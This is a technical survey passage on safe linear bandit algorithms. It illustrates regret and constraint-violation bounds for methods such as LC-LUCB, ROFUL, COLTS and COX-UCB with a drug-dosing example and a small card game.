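If the agent is wrong about $B$, which describes how cost follows from utility, its safety certificate is invalid even though its confidence region is still valid. The region is computed from utility scores alone, so it doesn't depend on $B$. But the safety test uses $B$, so it computes the largest value of the wrong cost.

Suppose drug B causes one point of toxicity per point of relief, so a full unit has a toxicity of 5, but the doctor assumes 0.8 points. At first she knows only that the relief coefficients lie between 1 and 3 for A and between 4 and 6 for B, so she gives at most 0.31 units of B with a full unit of A. The true toxicity is 2.56, which happens to be safe. When the ranges have narrowed to those given earlier, she gives 0.41 units and slightly exceeds the limit. Once she knows the relief coefficients exactly, she gives half a unit, and every patient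 on that mixture has an expected toxicity of 3.5.

More data make the doctor less safe, because the early uncertainty had been masking the error. She cannot detect the problem from her records, since the relief scores fit the model perfectly. She would need toxicity scores. If the noise in those scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging 64 scores from patients on the final mixture would reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point, half the size of the excess.

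If an agent knows the link only approximately, and the true matrix differs from $B$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in norm, it can restore the guarantee by adding $\varepsilon S \lVert x \rVert$ to the largest cost. But observing more utility scores never shrinks this margin. If the doctor has to allow for one point of toxicity per point of relief from drug B, she can give at most 0.4 units of it with a full unit of drug A, however well she knows the relief coefficients. If the original figure of 0.8 is correct, each patient loses half a point of relief, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

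A reward floor removes the risk of specifying the wrong matrix, but the agent still relies on reward to represent safety. Full doses of both drugs bring far more relief than any floor the doctor might set, so a certificate based on relief would let her prescribe them, however toxic they are.

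## Utility and cost measured separately

The doctor does not have to assume a link between relief and toxicity if she measures both. Each round then returns one noisy score for utility and one for each of the $m$ quantities that have a limit. The agent runs a separate ridge regression on each type of score to estimate the utility parameter, $\hat\theta_t$, and each cost parameter, $\hat c_t^{(i)}$. All $m + 1$ regressions share one design matrix because each patient's scores all come from the same doses. If the noise scales are equal, the agent gets $m + 1$ ellipsoids of the same size and shape around different centres. A single number, $\beta_t \lVert x \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$, then bounds the error in the predicted utility of $x$ and in each of its predicted costs. The agent divides $\delta$ among the regions, as it does whenever there are several limits.

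The agent now measures a strategy's cost each time it plays that strategy. After $n$ patients receive the same doses $x$, the norm $\lVert x \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$ is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent learns both how good and how costly $x$ is. Safe-LUCB needed a phase of random play because the utility scores for $x$ did not measure its cost. The methods below explore mostly by playing strategies that look good.

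### Mixing with the baseline

LC-LUCB, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, follows the usual rule of pessimism about cost and optimism about utility. It assumes the agent knows the baseline's utility $r_0$ and cost $c_0$, and uses the known cost to reduce the problem's dimension by one.

In the doctor's first example, the standard mixture of one unit of A and a quarter unit of B has a toxicity of 2. The mixture with half a unit of B equals 1.06 times the standard mixture plus a remainder of $(-0.06, 0.24)$ at right angles to it. The doctor knows that the first part has a toxicity of exactly 2.12. The remainder has a length of 0.24 and $c^*$ has a length of at most $S = 8$, so the remainder adds at most 1.94. The whole mixture therefore has a toxicity of at most 4.06, which the doctor knows before she has any data. Without the known baseline cost, the same bound on $c^*$ would allow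 a toxicity of 8.9. LC-LUCB subtracts the known part from every cost score and runs its cost regression only on the remainders.

The certified set may exclude the best safe strategy $x^*$, and LC-LUCB makes up for this by widening the utility region, as in the simple case treated earlier in which doing nothing was the baseline. With a general baseline, the agent can certify a mixture $\rho x^* + (1 - \rho) x_0$ instead of a scaled-down $x^*$. If it multiplies the utility radius by $\alpha_r$ and the cost radius by $\alpha_c$, some certified strategy always looks at least as good as $x^*$ really is, provided that

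$$\alpha_r \ge 1 + (1 + \alpha_c)\, \frac{1 - r_0}{\gamma - c_0} .$$

The numerator is the most utility that the baseline could be giving up, since utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the denominator is its slack. The same fraction appears in the regret bound, which is of order

$$\left( 1 + \frac{1 - r_0}{\gamma - c_0} \right) d \sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Suppose the baseline has a utility of 0.7 and a slack of 0.2, and $\alpha_c = 1$. Then $\alpha_r$ must be at least 4. If the slack falls to 0.05, $\alpha_r$ rises to 13, but with a baseline utility of 0.9 it would be only 5. A good baseline thus makes up for little slack, because the agent loses less utility while it stays close to the baseline.

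An agent that does not know $r_0$ and $c_0$ can estimate them by playing the baseline first. The regret of this phase is of order $\log(T/\delta)$ times the larger of $(1 - r_0)/(\gamma - c_0)^2$ and $1/(1 - r_0)$. When the slack $\gamma - c_0$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples this regret.

LC-LUCB also allows the set of permitted strategies to change from round to round, so a clinic could account for each patient's age and other illnesses. But the baseline must be available in every round and always have the same cost. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, call this assumption unrealistic because a single action is unlikely to be safe in every context. For example, a mixture that suits most patients may harm one with liver disease. The natural alternative is a baseline policy that prescribes a different safe treatment for each kind of patient, but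 its slack then varies from patient to patient, and the agent may not know the slack for a kind of patient it has never treated. Gangrade and Saligrama leave this as an open problem.

The set of strategies must also contain every point on the line between the baseline and each permitted strategy, a property called star-convexity. If the options were separate pills with unrelated effects and no doses in between, treating patients with the baseline pill would teach the doctor nothing about the others, and she could never try a second pill safely. With intermediate doses, she can move along the line a little at a time.

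Star-convexity also helps with computation when the set consists of finitely many lines from the baseline, such as one for each drug. On each line, the agent finds the farthest certified dose by a one-dimensional search. Optimistic utility is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the certified part of the line at one of the two ends, and the agent only has to compare those.

Pacchiano and colleagues also study a weaker constraint for separate options. The agent chooses a probability for each option, and only the resulting average cost must stay within the limit. With a limit of 0.4, it may choose by coin toss between two pills with expected costs of 0.2 and 0.6. A linear program finds the best probabilities in each round, and the regret with $K$ options is of order $\frac{1 - r_0}{\gamma - c_0}\sqrt{KT}$. This constraint seems reasonable for a company that wants to limit how many customers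 its notifications drive away, but in a trial of the two pills, half of the patients would get the one whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

### Choosing a direction and scaling it back

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids the widened utility region. Its baseline is doing nothing, so the slack is the whole limit $\gamma$. If doing nothing is safe and the best strategy has positive utility, the best strategy in any useful direction is the longest safe one. The agent therefore has to find the right proportions of the drugs and then the largest safe dose in those proportions.

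Their algorithm, ROFUL, separates the two steps. It first finds the strategy $\tilde x_t$ with the highest optimistic utility among all strategies that *might* be safe, meaning that

$$\langle \hat c_t, x \rangle - \beta_t \lVert x \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} \le \gamma .$$

It then multiplies $\tilde x_t$ by the largest factor $\rho_t \le 1$ for which the result passes the usual worst-case test, and plays $x_t = \rho_t \tilde x_t$.

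The doctor's second trial shows how ROFUL differs from enlarged optimism. Its design matrix was $\mathrm{diag}(100, 25)$, the radius 2, the estimated utilities $(0.4, 0.7)$, the estimated costs $(0.3, 0.5)$ and the limit 0.6. A full unit of both drugs might be safe, and it has the highest optimistic utility. Its cost could be as high as 1.25, so ROFUL scales it back to 0.48 units of each drug. If the doctor knew only that the utility parameter has a length of at most 1, enlarged optimism would multiply the utility radius by $1 + 2/0.6 \approx 4.3$. The extra weight on uncertainty favours B, the less tested drug, so she would give 0.67 units of B alone. If the estimates are right, the patient gets 0.53 points of relief under ROFUL and 0.47 under enlarged optimism.

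A short calculation shows why scaling back does not spoil the regret. Write $\beta$ for the radius, $u^*$ for the utility of $x^*$, and $w = \lVert \tilde x_t \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$. Because $\tilde x_t$ might be safe, its largest cost is at most $\gamma + 2\beta w$. The scaling factor is therefore at least $\gamma / (\gamma + 2 \beta w)$, as it was for the scaled-down $x^*$ under enlarged optimism, which implies

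$$1 - \rho_t \le \frac{2 \beta \lVert x_t \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}}{\gamma} .$$

Since $x^*$ is among the strategies that might be safe, the optimistic utility of $\tilde x_t$ is at least $u^*$, and its true utility is at least $u^* - 2\beta w$. The regret in the round is then at most

$$(1 - \rho_t)\, u^* + 2 \beta \lVert x_t \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} \le 2 \left( 1 + \frac{u^*}{\gamma} \right) \beta \lVert x_t \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

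Over all rounds, this sums to order $d\sqrt{T}/\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is small compared with $u^*$. Enlarged optimism gives the same expression if the agent is given $u^*$ exactly. In practice, the agent has to fix the enlargement in advance from an upper bound on $u^*$, and a loose bound makes it explore too much. ROFUL doesn't need this bound, and its scaling factor improves as data accumulate.

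ROFUL does not always have the smaller published bound. Apart from shared factors, the bounds contain $(\lVert \theta^* \rVert + S_c)/\gamma$ for ROFUL and $(S_\theta + \gamma)/\gamma$ for enlarged optimism, where $S_\theta$ and $S_c$ are the assumed maximum lengths of the utility and cost parameters. If both maximums are 1 and the true utility parameter $\theta^*$ has length 0.5, a limit of $\gamma = 0.8$ gives about 1.9 for ROFUL and 2.25 for enlarged optimism, while $\gamma = 0.2$ gives 7.5 for ROFUL and 6 for enlarged optimism.

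Simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues roughly agree. For each of two ranges of the limit, they ran 30 random problems with ten directions. ROFUL had lower average regret than enlarged optimism when the limit was between 0.25 and 1. When it was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but enlarged optimism's regret varied less from problem to problem.

Thinking in directions also yields better bounds when one direction is clearly the best. Suppose that no safe strategy in any other direction comes within $\Delta$ of the best utility. ROFUL then picks a wrong direction at most on the order of $d^2 \log^2 T / (\gamma^2 \Delta^2)$ times. An agent that knows $\Delta$ can stop comparing directions after that and only adjust the dose, and its total regret is of order

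$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2 \Delta} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\gamma} .$$

When $T$ is large, the second term dominates. It does not depend on the number of drugs, but it still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ because the agent's estimate of the largest safe dose is never exact.

For finitely many directions, Hutchinson and colleagues propose a second algorithm that drops poor directions in phases of doubling length. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}/\gamma^2$, which grows more slowly with the dimension but depends more strongly on the limit. The proof requires independent noise. ROFUL still had lower regret in a simulation with ten dimensions.

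### Soft constraints without a baseline

If the agent is allowed to exceed the limit at first, it can skip scaling the strategy back. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) analyses an agent that plays $\tilde x_t$ itself, the strategy with the highest optimistic utility among those that might be safe. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2024), by the same three researchers, develops the approach further.

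Such an agent needs no baseline. As long as the regions contain the true parameters, $x^*$ is among the strategies that might be safe, so the agent always has something to play, even before it has data. It also needs no enlarged utility region, because the highest utility the region allows for its choice is at least the true utility of $x^*$. The regret in round $t$ is then at most $2 \beta_t \lVert x_t \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$. The violation has the same bound, since some parameter in the cost region puts the cost of $x_t$ within the limit, and the true cost differs from that by at most twice the margin. Total regret and total violation are both of order $d\sqrt{T}$, and slack does not appear in either bound.

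The doubly optimistic rule eventually stops choosing unsafe strategies because playing them provides evidence that they are unsafe. In the doctor's second trial, it prescribes a full unit of both drugs. If the cost of this treatment is 0.8, as estimated, each dose exceeds the limit of 0.6 by 0.2 but also reduces the uncertainty about the treatment. If the estimates and the radius stay the same, the treatment's lowest possible cost reaches the limit after 80 patients, when the total violation is 16, and the doctor moves on to milder doses. Under a hard constraint, the doctor would have had to rule out this treatment without giving it to anyone.

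Chen and colleagues count only the positive part of the regret in each round:

$$\sum_{t \le T} \max\left(0,\ \langle \theta^*, x^* - x_t \rangle\right) .$$

Regret is summed only over rounds where the utility falls below that of $x^*$, because otherwise an unsafe strategy with a higher utility would cancel regret from other rounds. No method can keep both this total and the total violation below order $\sqrt{T}$ on every problem. This lower bound holds even for problems in which every wrong corner of the safe set is worse by a constant amount in utility or safety. Such problems would be easy if the agent knew the constraints, and therefore the corners, because its regret could then grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$.

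The hard part is locating the best corner. Suppose the doctor knows that she should give a full unit of A and only has to find the right dose of B. That dose is the one at which toxicity just reaches the limit, and she can estimate it from $T$ noisy scores only to within about $1/\sqrt{T}$. In each round her dose is off by roughly that much, and the patient either gets less relief than possible or exceeds the toxicity limit. Over $T$ rounds the errors add up to order $\sqrt{T}$.

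A doctor under a hard constraint gives the largest dose that is certainly safe, so any error in the dose reduces relief. The doubly optimistic rule gives the largest dose that might be safe. While the region is valid, that dose is never below the best one, so patients lose no relief but may suffer excess toxicity. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for polytope constraints. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\log^2 T$, with constants that depend on the problem, while its total violation is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, $\log^2 T$ is about 190 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

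The proof relies on a polytope having finitely many corners. The algorithm always chooses a corner of the estimated safe set, where at least $d$ estimated constraints bind. A wrong combination of constraints can look best only while the uncertainty at its corner exceeds the larger of its shortfall in utility and its excess in cost. Each time the algorithm plays such a corner, this uncertainty shrinks, so the algorithm soon settles on the right combination.

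The violations that remain are mostly small. If we ignore violations up to any fixed tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the rest also sum to order $\log^2 T$. Chen and colleagues argue that many real limits allow such a tolerance. A patient whose liver score falls slightly below the limit is hardly worse off than one just above it. The limit also applies only to an average.

This argument is convincing for small violations late in a long run, but less so for early ones. In the example, 80 patients in a row received a treatment whose expected toxicity was a third above the limit. Lowering the limit slightly to leave a margin for error would do little to protect them, because the early uncertainty is much larger than any such margin. Soft constraints are better suited to a website that can tolerate annoying some early visitors than to a trial where early patients are harmed.

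### Random draws in place of a search

Doubly optimistic play is difficult to compute because the set of strategies that might be safe is generally not convex, even if the permitted strategies form a polytope. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, the standard way around this requires solving up to $(2d)^{m+1}$ optimisation problems per round, or about 3.6 trillion for nine drugs and nine limits. Hard constraints are easier because the worst-case test is convex, but Gangrade and Saligrama note that optimising over such curved constraints often takes ten times as long as over linear ones.

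Their method, COLTS, replaces the search over the regions with a random draw. It draws one vector $\zeta$ and shifts all the estimates by the same amount, the utility estimate upwards and every cost estimate downwards:

$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta_t + \beta_t V_t^{-1/2} \zeta, \qquad \tilde c^{(i)} = \hat c_t^{(i)} - \beta_t V_t^{-1/2} \zeta .$$

It then finds the best strategy as if the shifted parameters were true. If the permitted strategies form a polytope, this is a linear program.

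If the draw in the doctor's second trial is $\zeta = (1, -0.5)$, the shift is $(0.2, -0.2)$, which changes the utilities from $(0.4, 0.7)$ to $(0.6, 0.5)$ and the costs from $(0.3, 0.5)$ to $(0.1, 0.7)$. Drug A now appears more effective and less toxic than before, while B appears less effective and more toxic. The linear program's solution is a full unit of A and 0.71 units of B, though another draw could favour B.

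Coupling the shifts makes $x^*$ more likely to look both attractive and safe in the same draw. The estimated utility of $x^*$ is too low by at most $\beta_t \lVert x^* \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$, and each estimated cost is too high by at most the same amount. If the shift along $x^*$ is at least that large, it corrects all $m + 1$ errors at once. For normally distributed $\zeta$, this happens with probability about 16 percent, regardless of the number of constraints. With independent draws for the utility and each of nine costs, the guaranteed probability would be $0.16^{10}$, or about one in a hundred million. In experiments with independent draws, Gangrade and Saligrama found that the method made useful choices less often as the number of constraints grew.

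COLTS has one version for hard constraints and two for soft ones.

S-COLTS, the hard version, moves the result of the linear program towards a known safe baseline until the result passes the worst-case test. In the doctor's example, the baseline is doing nothing and the largest cost of the chosen mixture is about 1.01, so she gives 60 percent of the mixture, or 0.60 units of A and 0.43 of B. The method still uses the confidence region, but only to find one number between 0 and 1. If the agent does not know the baseline's slack, it first plays the baseline until it has a reliable lower bound on that slack.

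R-COLTS is a soft version that makes several draws per round, solves a linear program for each, and plays the strategy from the draw with the highest shifted utility. If each draw succeeds with a probability of 16 percent, the chance that 27 draws all fail is less than 1 percent. The number of draws has to grow like $\log t$ to keep the total failure probability over all rounds small.

E-COLTS makes one draw per round and adds some forced exploration. It requires a strictly safe strategy to exist, but the agent need not know which one it is. Its bound is the lowest that any strictly safe strategy gives.

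The table lists the guarantees up to constants and logarithmic factors. "Gap" is the utility that the baseline gives up, and "slack" is the baseline's slack.

| Method | What it requires | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | known safe baseline | $(1 + \text{gap}/\text{slack})\, d\sqrt{T}$ | 0 |
| S-COLTS | known safe baseline | $(1 + \text{gap}/\text{slack})\, d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, plus $d^2\, \text{gap}/\text{slack}^2$ | 0 |
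| Doubly optimistic play | some safe strategy exists | $d\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| R-COLTS | some safe strategy exists | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| E-COLTS | some strictly safe strategy exists | as S-COLTS for the most favourable such strategy, but with a second term of order $1/\text{slack}^4$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

The random methods are worse than the exact searches by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. A draw needs a total length of about $\sqrt{d}$ to have a reasonable chance of being large enough in the one direction that matters, and this adds unnecessary noise in all the other directions. Gangrade and Saligrama note that every known efficient method for linear bandits has this extra factor, with or without safety constraints.

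Their experiments use one problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints, in which doing nothing is always safe. They ran each method 100 times for 50,000 rounds with $\delta = 0.1$. In pilot runs, draws of length 0.5 were almost always optimistic, so they used this length instead of the 5.2 that the theory requires. The regret bounds therefore do not cover these runs, but the safety guarantee of S-COLTS still does because it does not depend on how the agent draws $\zeta$.

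Safe-LTS, which Moradipari and colleagues published in 2021, draws a random utility parameter but keeps the curved safety constraints. Under the hard constraint, neither Safe-LTS nor S-COLTS broke a limit in any of 100 runs, although $\delta = 0.1$ would have allowed violations in about ten. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and took 18.7 minutes on a laptop for all 100 runs, compared with 96.7 minutes for Safe-LTS.

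The soft version with a single draw per round had a median regret of about 600, much closer to $\sqrt{T \log T}$ (about 750 here) than to $d\sqrt{T \log T}$ (about 6,600). The total violation was about 3,300, or half of $d\sqrt{T \log T}$. Although the violation grows sublinearly in theory, the average excess over the 50,000 rounds was still nearly 0.07 per round, about a quarter of the limit of 0.27. A second draw per round lowered the regret considerably and raised the violation slightly, and a third draw had less effect.

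### Ordinary samples and coherent access

All these methods learn from one noisy score of each kind per round. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* examines how much of the regret is due to this form of access. In its main model, utility and costs have the same linear averages as before, but a quantum computer simulates the experiment. This gives the agent coherent access, meaning it can keep all possible results in superposition, process them together, and run the simulation backwards, instead of reading off one random result. Patients can't be queried this way, so the paper's example is tuning the microwave pulse that reads out a quantum bit. A stronger pulse makes the reading more accurate but is more likely to push the device into an unwanted energy state, and the safety constraint limits the probability of that happening.

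With ordinary samples, the worst-case expected regret is at least of order $(d - 1)\sqrt{T}$ for $d \ge 2$ and $T \ge (d-1)^2$. This holds even if the constraints never bind and the agent computes on a quantum computer, because the agent still gets all its information from ordinary samples.

To estimate an average to within $\varepsilon$, an agent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ ordinary samples but only about $1/\varepsilon$ coherent queries. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 samples or 100 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

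The paper's algorithm, QRS-COLTS, uses this in a staged version of S-COLTS. In each stage it draws several shifts, keeps the most promising result, moves it back towards the baseline until it is certifiably safe, and then queries this one strategy many times. Suppose the uncertainty about the strategy is $w$. Its shortfall in utility is then at most a multiple of $w$, and the stage lasts long enough to estimate its scores to within about $w$. With coherent access this takes about $1/w$ queries, each of which loses about $w$, so the regret of a stage does not grow as $w$ shrinks. Ordinary samples would need $1/w^2$ rounds and lose about $1/w$ in total. Each completed stage also multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by at least a constant, so only about $d \log T$ stages fit into $T$ queries. The total regret is of order

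$$\sqrt{m+1}\ d^2 \log^{3/2} T \left( 1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{slack}} \right)$$

up to further logarithmic factors, and with high probability every query is safe. The regret cannot stop growing altogether, because the paper also proves a lower bound of order $d^{3/2} \log(1 + T/d^{3/2})$.

Coherent access does not remove the price of having little slack. For two dimensions and a single constraint, any agent that chooses one strategy per query and stays safe throughout with probability at least 3/4 has, on some problem, a regret of order

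$$\text{gap} \cdot \min\left(T, \frac{1}{\text{slack}}\right)$$

with probability at least 1/2, even if it knows the slack exactly. For ordinary samples, Gangrade and Saligrama credit Pacchiano and colleagues with showing that a term of order $\text{gap}/\text{slack}^2$ is unavoidable.

The two powers of the slack match the two rates of estimation. Near a baseline with little slack, the expected scores under a dangerous cost parameter and a harmless one differ only by about the slack, and the agent has to tell the two parameters apart before it can move away from the baseline. With a gap of 0.3 and a slack of 0.01, the agent loses on the order of 3,000 points of utility with ordinary samples and 30 with coherent access. As the slack approaches zero, the bound for coherent access becomes proportional to $T$, as in the impossibility result for baselines that lie exactly on the limit. It is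 still open whether the factor $1/\text{slack}$ must also multiply the terms in $d$ and $\log T$, as it does in the bound for QRS-COLTS.

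## Games in which the opponent's moves are observed

An agent that plays a card game knows the payoffs but not how its opponent will play. Bernasconi-de-Luca, Cacciamani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Opponents under Utility Constraints in Sequential Games*, study an agent that plays the same game many times against one human. The agent tries to win as much as possible while keeping the human's expected utility between two limits, $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$, because people give up if they lose too often and get bored if they win too often. Serious games, which train people in fields such as healthcare, also lose players if the tasks are too hard or too easy.

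The COX-UCB algorithm assumes that the human follows a fixed strategy $y^*$. She may choose her moves at random, but the probabilities stay the same from game to game. The agent builds a confidence region for $y^*$ from the moves it observes.

### Strategies as sequences

In one small card game, the agent draws a high or a low card with equal probability, and the human does not see it. She can fold and lose 1 coin, or call. If she calls, the agent can stop or raise. If it stops, it shows its card, and she loses 2 coins if the card is high or wins 2 if it is low. If it raises, she can fold and lose 2 coins, or call again and play for 4 coins.

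An information set, or infoset, groups the positions that a player cannot tell apart. The human has one infoset at the start and another after a raise. Each contains two positions, one for each card, and she has to play the same way in both positions.

Suppose the opponent calls with probability 0.6 at the start and with probability 0.5 after a raise. If the agent raises, she makes both calls with probability $0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.3$. Her expected utility contains this product of two unknown probabilities, so it is not linear in them.

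The sequence form restores linearity by treating the product as a single number. A sequence is a list of one player's own actions from the start of the game. A strategy gives each sequence the probability that the player takes all of its actions, provided that chance and the other player allow it. The human's strategy is then

$$y^* = (1,\ y_F,\ y_C,\ y_{CF},\ y_{CC}) = (1,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$$

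for the empty sequence, folding at once, calling, calling and then folding, and calling twice. The entries must satisfy $y_F + y_C = 1$ and $y_{CF} + y_{CC} = y_C$. The agent's strategy $x$ has an entry for the empty sequence and entries for stopping and raising with each card. This works in any game with perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier.

The probability of each possible ending is a chance probability times one entry of $x$ times one entry of $y^*$. Multiplying by the payoffs and adding up the endings gives the human's expected utility as

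$$x^\top U_{\mathrm H}\, y^* = \langle U_{\mathrm H}\, y^*, x \rangle ,$$

where the agent knows the matrix $U_{\mathrm H}$ from the rules. The cost parameter is therefore $c^* = U_{\mathrm H}\, y^*$, and another known matrix gives the utility parameter, $\theta^* = U_{\mathrm A}\, y^*$. As in Safe-LUCB, the agent has only one unknown vector to learn, but here the link between utility and cost comes from the rules of the game.

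The sequence form is also compact. In three-card Kuhn poker, a standard test game, a player has 64 plans for what to do in every situation but only 13 sequences.

In the small game, an agent that never raises gives the human an expected utility of $-y_F = -0.4$. If it raises with every high card and no low one, her expected utility is $y_{CF} - 1 = -0.7$. The agent wins what she loses, so it prefers to raise. If the limits on her expected utility are $-0.75$ and 0, the agent's best strategy within them is to raise with every high card and one low card in six, which lowers her expected utility to exactly $-0.75$.

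### Regions from counted moves

If the human had only one infoset, the agent would simply count her moves. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ and $\hat p_t(a)$ its frequency in $t$ games. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues show that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\left| \hat p_t(a) - p(a) \right| \le \frac{5}{2} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

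After 10,000 games with $\delta = 0.05$, each action's probability lies within about 0.05 of its observed frequency. The result requires $\delta \le 3 e^{-4k/5}$, where $k$ is the number of actions, so $\delta = 0.05$ covers at most five actions. For ten actions, $\delta$ must be at most about 0.001, which widens the margin to 0.07.

With several infosets, the agent sees only the moves on the path that the game actually took. If the human folds at once, it does not learn how she would have responded to a raise. How often she reaches an infoset $J$ depends partly on the agent, so COX-UCB corrects the counts for the agent's own play. Let $\rho_s(J)$ be the probability that chance and the agent's strategy in game $s$ lead to $J$, provided that the human plays towards it. The agent knows this number. If $\bar\rho_t(J)$ is its average over $t$ games and $N_t(J,a)$ counts how often she took action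 $a$ at $J$, then the estimate for the sequence that ends with $a$ is

$$\hat y_t = \frac{N_t(J,a)}{t\, \bar\rho_t(J)}, \qquad \text{with margin} \quad \frac{5}{2 \bar\rho_t(J)} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta_J)}{t}} .$$

The region $\mathcal{Y}_t$ contains every valid strategy whose entries all lie within these margins. It contains $y^*$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the $\delta_J$ add up to $\delta$.

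Suppose the agent has played 10,000 games and raised with probability 1/2 after every call, regardless of its card. With $\delta = 0.05$ split equally between the two infosets, typical counts would give the following intervals.

| Human's sequence | Count | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold at once | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Call | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Call, then fold after a raise | 1,500 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
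| Call, then call again | 1,500 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |

How often the agent raises determines how much it learns about the last two rows. If it had raised with probability of only 5 percent, the margin for those rows would be 1.09, and the intervals would rule out nothing.

The proof has a gap that matters for safety. It treats the counts at an infoset as draws from one fixed distribution, with a fictitious extra action for the games in which the human took none of the real ones. (The condition on $\delta_J$ should count this action too, which leaves room for four real ones at $\delta_J = 0.05$.) But COX-UCB changes its strategy in response to what it has seen, so the probabilities differ from game to game and depend on earlier moves. The gap is easy to close. If one subtracts from each observation its expected value given the past, the remaining errors have mean zero whatever the agent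 does, as in the least-squares proof. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives the margin

$$\frac{1}{\bar\rho_t(J)} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2t}}$$

for $K$ intervals together. In the example $K = 4$, and the margin for the last two rows falls from 0.11 to 0.03. So the bound that holds for adaptive play is also much tighter here.

A newer method bounds the expected payoff of a whole strategy instead of each probability. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, consider an agent that knows the payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and learns a best response to a fixed opponent. For a strategy without random choices, their margin is $\sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta) / (3m)}$, where $m$ is the smallest of a set of counts, one for each possible ending of a game under that strategy. Each count is the number of games in which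 the agent's planned moves allowed that ending. Games played with other strategies are included if those strategies agree on the agent's moves that lead to the ending.

This margin does not depend on the size of the tree. The estimates for different endings depend on each other, since a game that reaches one ending cannot reach another, but Shah and colleagues prove that this dependence only makes their sum more reliable. The bound covers one strategy at a time, so to be able to certify any of the 64 plans in three-card Kuhn poker, an agent has to divide $\delta$ among them, which makes the margin about 50% wider.

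### Certifying both limits

A strategy passes COX-UCB's test if the human's expected utility stays within the limits for every $y$ in the region:

$$\min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_{t-1}} x^\top U_{\mathrm H}\, y \ge \gamma_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_{t-1}} x^\top U_{\mathrm H}\, y \le \gamma_{\max} .$$

After the 10,000 games in the table, the strategy of raising with every high card and no low card does not pass. The human's utility is $y_{CF} - 1$, which could be anywhere from $-0.81$ to $-0.59$. If the estimate stays at 0.30 and the agent keeps reaching the second infoset as often as before, the strategy passes after about 48,000 games, which would take the human 16 months at 100 games a day. With the Azuma–Hoeffding margin, the strategy passes after 10,000 games.

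The region has flat sides, so linear-programming duality turns each of the two tests into a finite list of linear inequalities. Each test has one inequality for each of the human's sequences and one for the limit, for a total across both tests of 12 in the small game and 28 in three-card Kuhn poker. The number of multipliers also grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, whereas the number of complete plans can grow exponentially.

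The probability $1 - \delta$ applies to each game separately. To get a guarantee for the whole run, an agent can use $\delta / (t(t+1))$ in game $t$, since these levels add up to at most $\delta$. In the example, the strategy then passes after about 300,000 games instead of 48,000 with COX-UCB's margin. With the tighter margin, about 20,000 games are enough even for the whole-run guarantee.

At the start, there may be no strategy that passes the safety test. In the small game, a human who always folds at once loses 1 coin per game whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot guarantee the lower limit of $-0.75$ until it has seen her call often enough. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues assume that the agent has some earlier data, perhaps from similar users. Their experiments instead begin with 1,000 games of pure exploration, which no safety certificate covers.

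Once the agent has a few certified strategies, it can explore without breaking the limits. Suppose it has played 10,000 games without raising and knows only that the human folds at once with probability between 0.35 and 0.45. Even in the worst case, where she calls every raise, the agent can raise with up to 54 percent of its high cards and learn from those games how she responds.

### Two ways to choose among certified strategies

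COX-UCB is optimistic about its own payoff. It plays

$$x_t \in \arg\max_{x} \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_{t-1}} x^\top U_{\mathrm A}\, y ,$$

where $x$ ranges over the certified strategies that also give each complete sequence of the agent's actions a minimum probability. This minimum is roughly $2\eta/\sqrt{\ln t}$ for a chosen constant $\eta$, and it keeps $\bar\rho_t(J)$ from becoming too small. Playing a random strategy in some games would also provide exploration, but it could break the limits.

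The optimistic rule has to choose $x$ and $y$ together, which is harder than solving a linear program. A variant called ψ-COX-UCB uses the current estimate $\hat y_{t-1}$ instead of the most favourable $y$ in a fraction ψ of the games, so the agent only has to solve a linear program in those games. Both rules choose from the same certified set, so the variant keeps the same safety guarantee.

Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ for the optimistic rule. Their definition of regret is more lenient than in the earlier cases, because it compares the agent with the best strategy in the current *certified* set. If never raising were the only certified strategy in the small game, the agent would earn 0.40 coins per game and have no regret, although the best truly safe strategy earns 0.75. Amani and colleagues counted such losses as the "regret of safety".

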